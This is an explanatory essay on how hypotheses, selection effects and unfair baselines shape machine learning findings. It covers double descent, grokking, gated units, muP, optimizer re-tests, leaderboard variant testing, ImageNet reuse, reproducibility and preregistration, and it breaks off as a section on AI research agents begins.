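In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues proposed a revised curve. They trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error on new images fell and then rose, as in the textbook curve, to a peak where the number of parameters equalled the number of examples. In larger models it fell again, to below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called double descent.

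Belkin and colleagues proposed that a model at the peak in test error has only just enough parameters to fit every example, so it has to use whatever solution does so, however contorted. A larger model can fit the examples in many ways, and training tends to pick one with small weights, which usually gives a smoother function. Extra parameters can allow smaller weights. For example, if the weights must add up to 1, a single weight must be 1, but four weights can each be ¼, which lowers the sum of their squares from 1 to ¼. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten data points with 40 features and then with 4,000, the overall size of the weights (suitably scaled) fell from about 695 to about 159.

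In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) turned the pattern into a numbered hypothesis. They defined a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error, and predicted that test error would peak when this equals the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so test error should be able to fall, rise and fall again within one run. More data moves the peak towards larger models, so extra data should sometimes make a model worse. They found both effects. In one translation task, some models did worse with 4.5 times as many training sentences.

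Ordinary practice would not have suggested these surprising consequences. But the team could not say how wide the region around the peak is, and their hypothesis allows the error to rise or fall within it, so a failed prediction would be easy to excuse. The peak was also clearest when they had deliberately mislabelled some of the training examples. The paper states the hypothesis before the results, but a reader can't tell whether the team formed it before running the experiments.

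Double descent was surprising partly because earlier findings had been forgotten. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that physicists had demonstrated the effect with artificial data in 1989, and that Robert Duin had found it in real data by 2000. Kuhn's anomalies violate a shared expectation, and the expectation that double descent violated had stayed in textbooks for about thirty years after someone published a counterexample.

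Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that generalization never needed rethinking, because decades-old theory already covers these results. One version says that, with probability 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and P is a weight given to the solution before anyone sees the data. The number of parameters does not appear. One way to set P is to give more weight to solutions that a short computer file can describe, halving it for each extra bit.

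The formula gives different results for the two rows of the table. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If a network's solution could be compressed to 10,000 bits (an invented figure), the formula would guarantee with 95% confidence that the gap is at most 26 points. A solution that memorises 50,000 random labels needs about 166,000 bits, because each label is a random choice among ten classes and takes about 3.3 bits to record. The formula then allows a gap of over 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

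Wilson's argument about what the older theory permits is convincing, but it is weaker as an objection to Zhang and colleagues, because Wilson agrees that the particular theories they criticised fail. The formula also doesn't explain why training finds compressible solutions, and Wilson applies it to results that people already knew. The discussion continued in 2026. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) analyses the random-label results as a puzzle about generalization, and *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) offers another account of the second descent.

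Few practitioners have to worry about the peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that the usual precautions against overfitting tend to remove it, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

### Grokking: many explanations after a surprise

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 like the hours on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of the table. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of that half right. On the other half it did little better than guessing for about 100,000 steps, then improved until it was almost perfect at around a million. The team called this late improvement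 grokking.

People tend to stop training when results on held-out examples no longer improve, so someone else would probably have stopped this run long before then. The team ended most of its experiments at 100,000 steps, but it extended this one to a million and turned off weight decay to show how late the improvement can begin.

Much of the paper is systematic exploration of the kind Steinle describes. The team varied the arithmetic operation, the share of the table used for training and the optimizer. When the network trained on 25–30% of one table, removing 1% of the data made it take 40–50% longer to generalize. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as much data as with most other changes the team tried. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorized the training examples, even with 95% of the table. The team offered a few tentative reasons for these patterns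 but no general explanation.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed a testable explanation of grokking. In their account, a network can fit its training examples with weights of many sizes, but does well on new examples only when the weights are within a narrower range. A network that starts with large weights quickly fits the training examples, then takes a long time to reach that range. If this is right, researchers should be able to cause grokking in ordinary tasks and prevent it in arithmetic. Liu and colleagues did both, causing it in tasks with images, language and molecules. These predictions could have failed, so their success is better evidence than a good fit to the original curves. But Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that causing grokking outside arithmetic took much larger starting weights than people normally use.

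Neel Nanda, whose Othello project appears earlier, took a different approach with four colleagues in 2023. They examined the inside of a network that had learned addition modulo a prime number, and found that it represented numbers as angles on a circle. To add two of them, it used the school identity

cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v.

Angles suit the task because they also wrap round. Power and colleagues had already noticed circles when they plotted their networks' weights. Once Nanda's team knew what to measure, they saw the circular method develop gradually while accuracy on new examples stayed flat. Accuracy rose sharply only as the network discarded what it had memorised. So part of the surprise came from using accuracy as the measure, much as the surprise in the Othello case came from the labels.

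This explains one network in detail, but probably not grokking in general. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers. They could also cause the delay by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) cites accounts of grokking based on compression, numerical precision and an "entanglement transition", among others. Some of these may be compatible, since different causes could produce the same delay.

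Jeffares and van der Schaar made up a theory to show how easy it is to explain a curve after the fact. They counted how many of a network's parameters become prime numbers when rounded, and found that the count tracked performance on new examples in one case of double descent and one of grokking, though nobody believes that prime numbers are responsible. They argue that a theory has to predict something besides the curve it was built to fit. They want researchers to use puzzles like double descent and grokking to improve broad theories of learning, and to preregister more of their tests. They wrote that, as of 2025, attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings had failed.

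### Gated activation units: a gain without a reason

Most language models use a design called the Transformer, which alternates attention with feed-forward layers. In the original feed-forward layer, the program multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W₁, applies a simple function f (the activation function), and multiplies the result by another matrix W₂. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first part with a gate:

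- **ordinary layer:** f(xW₁) W₂
- **gated layer:** (f(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. When an entry of f(xW) is close to zero, it blocks the matching entry of xV, and otherwise it lets that entry through. Other researchers had introduced gated linear units a few years earlier, and Shazeer tested several versions of them in the Transformer.

A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so it might do better just because it is larger. Shazeer controlled for this by narrowing the gated layers from 3,072 units to 2,048, which kept the number of parameters the same. He then trained eight versions.

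| Version | Gated | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | No | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | No | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | No | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| GLU | Yes | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | Yes | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | Yes | 1.942 | 1.633 |

Shazeer repeated the short runs to measure seed noise, which most of the papers surveyed by Király and colleagues did not do. The standard deviations were between 0.003 and 0.010, so GEGLU's gain of 0.055 was many times larger than the noise. He did each long run only once, but all five gated versions beat all three ungated ones. If gating made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 56. The results on language-understanding benchmarks were noisier, though the gated versions led on most tasks.

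In the table, the bilinear version, which multiplies the two lists without an activation function, beat the original GLU. This suggests that the multiplication matters more than the shape of the gate. Shazeer did not follow this up, and offered no explanation beyond the "divine benevolence" that Morris quotes.

This comparison between methods is careful, but it doesn't test any idea about why gating should help. A year later, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reported a similar gain, with GEGLU lowering the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807.

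Others adopted the units without waiting for a theory. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used version in recent language models, and Hugging Face started its SmolLM3 design from a Llama design that includes it. Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons for the units' success "poorly understood". It proposes an explanation involving condition numbers, which measure how unequally a matrix stretches different directions. Training usually goes faster when the stretching is more even.

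### Maximal update parametrization: theory before experiment

The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one, so teams have to search again or extrapolate. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu published a theory that suggested a way around this. It describes what happens as a network's width, the number of values in each layer, grows towards infinity.

A simplified version of the argument needs only one output of one layer, computed as a weighted sum of n inputs. At the start of training the weights are random. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sum grows only as √n, and dividing the starting weights by √n keeps it steady. Updates behave differently. An optimizer such as Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, in whichever direction helps with the current examples, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. The output therefore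 moves by about

n × η

in one step. If a researcher makes the layer four times wider and keeps η the same, the output moves four times as far. To keep the movement the same, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

The full recipe has different rules for the first and last layers. Yang and Hu called it the maximal update parametrization because it lets every layer change as much as possible without the outputs growing out of control. It also led to the prediction that, if networks of every width behave alike under these rules, the best settings for a narrow network should also be best for a wide one once the rules have rescaled them.

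Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tested this on language models. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used those settings to train one with 6.7 billion, the size of one version of GPT-3. The large model did better than the published results for that version, and the search used only 7% as much computation as training the large model. No one had tuned the large model directly, so a wrong theory could easily have produced a poor model or a failed run. The theory was published before this test, so the order of the work is better documented than in most papers, although the researchers may have run smaller experiments while developing it.

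The argument above covers only width. Deeper networks and longer training can also change the best learning rate, and Yang and other colleagues later extended the theory to depth in a 2024 paper. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that the best learning rate carried over in most but not all of the cases tested. Marin, which rejected a theory-derived method of this kind, trained its 535-billion-parameter model with a formula in which the learning rate falls with width n as 1/n^0.34, much more slowly than 1/n. This shows that a team can train a very large model without relying on the theory, but it doesn't refute the theory, because Marin's formula also allows for the length of training and the model uses a different mixture of optimizers.

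### What the five cases have in common, and how typical they are

| Finding | Where the hypothesis came in | What tests found | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Before the method | Steadier inputs were not the cause | Still in use, and a smoother loss is a well-supported explanation |
| Random labels and double descent | An old expectation failed, then new hypotheses followed | The U-shaped curve is incomplete | Researchers disagree about how much was new |
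| Grokking | After the surprise | Some explanations predicted new results | Several explanations, little practical effect |
| Gated activation units | Nowhere in the original paper | The gain held up in a later comparison | Very widely used, reason still unclear |
| Maximal update parametrization | Before the main experiments | Settings carried over between widths in most cases | Useful within limits, and some teams do without it |

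Only the last case followed the textbook order and had a hypothesis that passed a serious test. Batch normalisation also followed that order, but its hypothesis failed three years later. In the generalisation and grokking cases, researchers revised or invented explanations after a result surprised them, then tested some of those explanations properly.

A technique's success depended surprisingly little on anyone being right about why it worked. Researchers kept using batch normalisation after its original explanation failed, and they adopted gated units without an explanation. This makes sense for users, since a lower loss is equally useful whatever its cause. But without a correct explanation, it is harder to predict where a technique will stop working. Researchers can see from the derivation for learning rates that it covers width but not depth, whereas Shazeer's table doesn't show a similar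 limit for gated units.

A correct hypothesis doesn't guarantee a useful technique either. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one, which they called a lottery ticket, that could learn just as well by itself. Jeffares and van der Schaar judge that later evidence strongly supports this. But the known way to find the small network is to train the large one first, so it doesn't avoid the work of training the large one. Frankle has since said that people should work on something else.

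These five cases can show that machine learning research sometimes proceeds in each of these ways, but they are a poor guide to how often, because the findings are all famous and people chose to write about them knowing how they turned out. Double descent and grokking became famous because they were surprising, so any list of well-known findings probably contains too many surprises. Theories whose predictions failed at the first attempt, and tricks that worked once and never again, are mostly forgotten.

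A fairer sample would be chosen without regard to success. The 2021 comparison that confirmed Shazeer's gain comes closer, because it retrained many published changes to the Transformer under similar conditions. Two other activation functions, ELU and SeLU, gave a higher loss than the original design. So did the Evolved Transformer, though it used about 13% less computation. Earlier papers had presented all three as improvements, in the Transformer or in another kind of network.

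## What trying many variants does to the reliability of results

A published gain can vanish in a re-test even if nobody cheated, as happened with some changes to the Transformer. When a researcher tries many variants and reports the highest score, that score is usually too high, because the top variant tends to be lucky as well as good. This upward bias is called the selection effect, and its size depends on how many variants the researcher tried and how noisy their scores are.

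### The best of twenty equal variants

Suppose that k variants of a model are equally good, and that seed noise shifts each variant's score by a random amount with standard deviation s. The researcher runs each variant once and picks the best. On average, its score exceeds its true level by

s × m_k

where m_k is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same formula for auctions, in which the winning bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most.

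Let Φ(x) be the chance that one draw falls below x, measured in standard deviations from the true level. The chance that all 20 variants fall below x is Φ(x)²⁰, which equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.966 and x is 1.82. The best of 20 therefore has an even chance of being more than 1.82 standard deviations above the true level. Its average excess is slightly higher, at 1.87 standard deviations, because the largest draw is occasionally very large. If the standard deviation s is 0.3 points, the expected excess is 0.3 × 1.87, or about 0.56 points.

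| Equally good variants tried | Expected excess when s = 0.3 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |

The excess grows quickly at first and then slowly as researchers try more variants. Running each variant with four seeds and averaging the scores would halve both the noise and the excess, but would take four times as much computation.

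Someone who tests the best of many variants as if it were the only one tried will too easily mistake chance for a real improvement. If each useless variant has a 5% chance of looking significantly better than a precisely measured baseline, the chance that at least one of 20 will do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that real differences between variants can only reduce the bias. Suppose the true scores of the 20 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The winner will then appear about 0.79 points better than the average variant. By Arbuzov's formula for this case, half of that lead is noise, so the winner is really about 0.40 points better. Trying many variants is a good way to find a better model, but the winning score tends to overstate the improvement.

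Many researchers test changes one at a time and keep whatever raises the score, which lets in some harmful changes. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 0.3 points, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The change will appear to help about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a calculation by which the measured effect in those cases is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.46 points. The researcher would then record an average gain of 0.16 points from a change that lowers the true score by 0.3.

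### What a fresh test removes and what it leaves

The researcher can remove the excess by running the winner again with new seeds and reporting only the new score. The noise in the new run played no part in the variant's win, so on average it doesn't inflate the score. Averaging the old and new scores would leave half of the excess. If the winner's new score is disappointing and the researcher retests the runner-up, and then the third-place variant, they are selecting again, this time on the new scores.

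HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) makes the selection effect larger and harder to see. A researcher who scores 20 equal variants on five benchmarks has 100 results to choose from, and the luckiest will be about 0.75 points too high if the noise is the same throughout. If that result comes from a mathematics benchmark, the researcher may think of a reason why the variant should be good at mathematics and write the paper as a test of that idea. Readers can't allow for the other 99 results, because the paper describes only one hypothesis and one test.

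A weakly tuned baseline adds an error that new seeds don't remove. Suppose an old method and a new one are equally good, and each method's score depends on its settings as in the example with unequal variants. The researcher tries 20 settings for the new method but runs the old one only at a setting from an earlier paper, and that setting is no better than average for this task. The new method will appear to lead by 0.79 points. A fresh test reduces the lead to 0.40, a real difference that comes from the tuning rather than the method.

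Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured both kinds of error in their own work. They wrote Orcetra, a program that automatically chooses and tunes a model for a table of data, and compared it with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon. With a limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra won on 57% of 513 datasets. But it picked its best model using the test set, which the other two programs used only once. It also let each model finish before checking the time limit, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds.

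Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, against 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon, and its lead over each was no longer statistically significant. On 104 datasets where they could isolate its effect, choosing on the test set added only 4.8 percentage points. Most of the rest came from the extra computing time.

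Before the correction, a significance test had estimated that if the programs were equally good, the chance of so large a lead over FLAML was about 1 in 10⁴⁵. Luck was not a plausible explanation for the lead, but the test could not detect that the comparison was unfair.

### Exploratory research written up as confirmatory

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most empirical machine learning research is exploratory but that researchers present it as confirmatory. In a typical paper, researchers introduce a method, compare it with older ones on some benchmarks to imply that it is better, and sometimes add a significance test. But they arrived at the method by trying versions of it, which Herrmann, Lange and colleagues say "largely invalidates" tests done afterwards. A significance test assumes that the researcher would have made the same comparison whatever the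 data had looked like. If different results would have led the researcher to choose a different version, the stated error rate is wrong, as it was for the 20 useless variants.

Their second objection applies even when researchers try only one version. The usual significance tests were designed for random samples from a defined population, such as voters in a country. Benchmark datasets are not chosen at random, and nobody has defined the population of datasets they are supposed to represent. A significant result on them therefore gives no clear guarantee about other datasets.

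Researchers can also choose which datasets to use. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, including a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, performance measure and way of averaging. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the scores can favour the new method without noticing.

Herrmann and colleagues want authors to label exploratory work as such, and conferences to accept papers that improve understanding without improving a score. They don't ask researchers to explore less or to run more significance tests. To confirm findings, they recommend that existing methods be compared by people who know all of them about equally well and who choose the datasets and the design beforehand. They also describe a proposal, modelled on drug trials, in which a method goes from a first idea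 through narrow and then broad tests until people know when it fails.

The argument about significance tests is sound, but how much it matters depends on the size of the gain. Shazeer's best gated unit lowered the loss by 0.055. Given the seed noise he measured, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good variants would be expected to gain at most about 0.032 by chance. When a gain is this much larger than chance would produce, readers don't need to know how many versions the researcher tried. Researchers also do a small piece of confirmatory research when they evaluate a finished method once on a test set they have never used. Herrmann and colleagues support their claim with a list of disappointing re-tests, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what share of machine learning results would fail to replicate.

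### Re-testing optimizers with a tuned baseline

The optimizers that compete with AdamW show how much a weak baseline can matter. Their inventors have mostly claimed that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues re-tested ten of them against AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), using models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speed-up by how much more text AdamW needed to reach the same loss, so a speed-up of 1.4 means AdamW needed 40% more text.

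Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, including AdamW. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change met that threshold. For AdamW, the settings included the learning rate, warm-up length, batch size and weight decay. Full searches took too much compute for the larger models, so the team searched only the settings that mattered most. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they used a formula fitted to the smaller ones.

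No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size their lower loss no longer led to better benchmark scores. The team also found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe from the GPT-3 paper made training a small model up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers. Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately, and their original claim of a 1.4-times speedup was the closest to what the re-test found.

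A baseline can be weak even after careful tuning. The inventors of an optimizer called Sophia searched for the best learning rate for their baseline, AdamW, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at a much lower rate than usual. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below half a billion parameters. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls, so researchers who compare unfinished runs may pick the worse one.

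The re-test has its own tuning problem. Wen and colleagues ran a full search at the largest model size to check their formula, but only for AdamW. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that poor settings explained why the advantage shrank in larger models. They adjusted the learning rate using the rules of maximal update parametrization and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. Muon, Soap and a third optimizer then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.

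The two teams agree that the estimate of a twofold speed-up was too high and that a good comparison requires tuning each method separately. They disagree about whether the remaining gain persists in larger models, and neither team trained a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

Earlier audits had found similar problems in other areas. In 2018 Melis and colleagues found that tuned LSTMs, an older kind of language model, beat more recent designs, as cited in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024). Also in 2018, Lucic and colleagues compared methods for generating images and found no evidence that the newer ones consistently outperformed the original from 2014. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined methods that learn to judge how similar two images are. Papers had often claimed to more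 than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but under equal conditions the improvements over time were marginal at best.

These audits can't give a failure rate for the whole field, because people tend to audit areas where they already suspect a problem, and an audit that overturns published claims is probably easier to publish than one that confirms them. The audits do show that a series of papers can report steady progress while the best method hardly improves.

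### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A 2025 dispute over the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, now called Arena, concerned the selection effect. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. If there are no ties, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled contests from January to March 2025 and identified the anonymous models that companies were testing before release. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

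To see how much luck could affect scores, the team entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11, so identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. A difference of 17 is not unusual, as Arena pointed out in its reply. But a company that could choose between the copies would still have gained by publishing the higher score. With the same noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high.

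The team's simulations gave larger effects, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the team had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That would correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points for each score, so much of the disagreement is about how noisy the scores are. Arena also argued that helping companies find their best model is useful. That is true when the variants really differ, but it doesn't justify publishing a winning score that is inflated by luck.

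The two sides agree that new votes reduce the bias. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several variants privately, but Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after release. This is a fresh test if the new votes outweigh the old ones. If Arena counts both, and the first 3,000 votes overstated a score by 11 points, 2,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about 7 points.

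New votes don't remove every advantage of private testing, because companies also receive the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this benchmark has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. If it carries over, new votes would confirm the higher score, because the model would be better at pleasing Arena's visitors.

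### Why reusing ImageNet did less harm than expected

If selecting among many variants makes results very unreliable, the effect should show up in ImageNet, because researchers had compared models on its images for most of a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set, following the original procedure for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could. When they ran existing models on the new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. On a new CIFAR-10 test set built the same way, it fell by 3 to 15 points.

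The order of the models hardly changed, however, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to quirks of the old test images, the newest models should have lost much of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because the new images were a little harder, not because the old ones had been overused.

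Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to a selection effect in the new test set. Recht's team had asked several people whether each candidate image matched its label, and used the share who said yes to choose images as clear as the old ones. Because each image got only a few answers, some unclear images got a high share of yes answers by chance and entered the test set. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

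Theorists had reason to expect much worse. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject could take a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions by submitting 1,000 sets of random answers and learning the score of each. The best set would get about 51.6% right from selection alone. The contestant could do better by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each question. Each set would now be slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote would combine those small advantages into a score of about 60%, though it would still get 50% on new questions.

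*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such attacks and proposes a leaderboard that reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. ImageNet had no such protection. One reason its scores remained useful is that researchers, unlike such an attacker, mostly work on ideas they expect to help on other images too, and use the score to decide whether an idea is worth keeping.

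*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason. ImageNet models share more mistakes than their accuracy alone would imply. Suppose two models are each right on 75% of 10,000 questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.61 points. If exactly one of the two is right on only 5% of the questions, the standard deviation is about 0.22 points. A test set that happens to be easy raises both scores together, so it gives neither model an advantage. Zhang and Zhao saw the same effect in Orcetra's search. A calculation that treated the noise in each model's score as independent allowed for an excess of 1.30 points, but the measured excess was only 0.27.

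Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different from it, and retrained well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their scores differed a lot between the two datasets. This is good evidence that years of competition on one benchmark had selected generally better designs.

The result may not extend to language models, because companies train them on different text and some of it resembles the tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave models the same extra training on each task before comparing them. This removed much of the newer models' apparent advantage over older models trained with a similar amount of computation. ImageNet researchers all had the same training images, so their comparisons mostly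 avoided this problem.

The ImageNet results are also compatible with the disappointing audits of optimizers. Recht and colleagues ran each model as its inventors had trained it, and the inventors had good reason to train it well. In an optimizer paper, the inventors of the new method usually train the old one too, and have less reason to train that one well. Unequal computing time also affected Orcetra's win rate more than choosing on the test set did. In these cases, unfair comparisons distorted the results more than lucky scores did.

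### Reproducing a result and testing its explanation

Another way to judge reliability is to have someone else repeat the work. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing new programs without looking at the original code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) report in *Position* that Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a paper as a success if at least 75% of its claims held up. The rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. Gundersen and colleagues think the overall figure is probably too high for machine learning in general, because Raff chose papers relevant to one software library and gained experience with similar methods along the way.

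Gundersen and colleagues began with 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They couldn't get the data or hardware needed for eight of them, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22.

| What the original authors had shared | Papers tried | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

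The sample is too small for precise rates. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and 15% to 58% for papers with data only. The team also counted a paper as partly reproduced if even one of its experiments gave a consistent result while others failed. But the team ran out of time on 12 attempts, and some of those papers might have been reproduced with more work.

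Coakley and colleagues used these success rates to estimate a trend. In 2024, 64% of experimental papers had open code and data, and another 27% had only open data. Multiplying these shares by the success rates gives 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%. The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. The estimate assumes that papers from every year and conference would succeed at the rates found in those 22 older papers, so it mainly measures how many authors share their code. The rise in code sharing may have reversed, since Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they examined, three of which Coakley and colleagues had also covered.

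Open code lets other people check that a program produces the published numbers, but rerunning it can reproduce errors in those numbers. With the original seeds, a variant that won by luck will win again, and the comparison will still use the same weak baseline. Hicsonmez and colleagues add that the code sometimes differs from the paper's description or contains mistakes such as training on test data. Writing a new program from the paper, as Raff did, is a better check.

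Neither approach tests why a method works, so researchers could reproduce all of a field's results and still be wrong about most of the explanations. For example, repeating the original batch normalisation experiments a hundred times would have confirmed the faster training, but it took a different experiment to show that the explanation for it was wrong.

### Preregistration at workshops

Preregistration deals with hidden selection more directly, because a public plan shows which comparisons the researcher meant to make. Machine learning researchers tried it at a series of workshops, including ones at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. Participants submitted an idea and a plan for testing it, without results. If reviewers accepted the proposal, the participants ran the experiments and could publish the outcome whether or not the idea had worked. Herrmann and colleagues call such efforts encouraging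 but insufficient, because researchers would also have to start valuing different kinds of experimental work.

A researcher could explore freely for months and then preregister only the final comparison between the finished method and its baseline. A good reason not to preregister the exploration is that the first bug or surprising result may make a plan obsolete, and a researcher who sticks to it will learn less than one who follows up the surprise. This reason doesn't apply to the final comparison, because the method is finished by then.

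Reviewers who see no results also have to rely on how convincing an idea sounds. They might have accepted batch normalisation for its plausible but incorrect explanation and rejected gated units because they came with no explanation. A public plan also gives competitors time to try the idea before its authors do.

Herrmann and colleagues cite a broader objection, that psychology may not be mature enough to justify confirmatory research, and think something similar holds for machine learning. If nobody can say which datasets a claim is meant to cover, fixing the test beforehand makes the result more credible but doesn't show how widely it applies. Herrmann and colleagues still want more confirmatory studies, though they accept that any one of them settles little.

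The hardest problem is verifying a preregistration when experiments are quick and cheap. A medical trial involves patients and hospitals, so it is hard to run one in secret and register it afterwards. But a machine learning researcher can train a small model in ten minutes, see that the idea works and then submit the plan. Marin's public forecasts are more convincing in this respect because hardly anyone could afford to train a 535-billion-parameter model twice to fake a prediction.

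## AI agents that do research: progress with and without revised hypotheses

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the output to the text so far, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next command. Developers can save every step, so an agent can leave a nearly complete record of its work, whereas a person who trains a model in secret before registering a plan leaves no public record of it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes storing agents' reasoning, data and code so that people can search them for mistakes or fraud. Researchers can also use these records, called traces, to check whether an agent stated a hypothesis, tested it and changed it afterwards.

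A trace records what the model wrote, which may differ from what led to its next command. Traces are still better evidence than most of what we have on human researchers, who seldom write down what they expect at each step.

### A loop that keeps whatever raises the score

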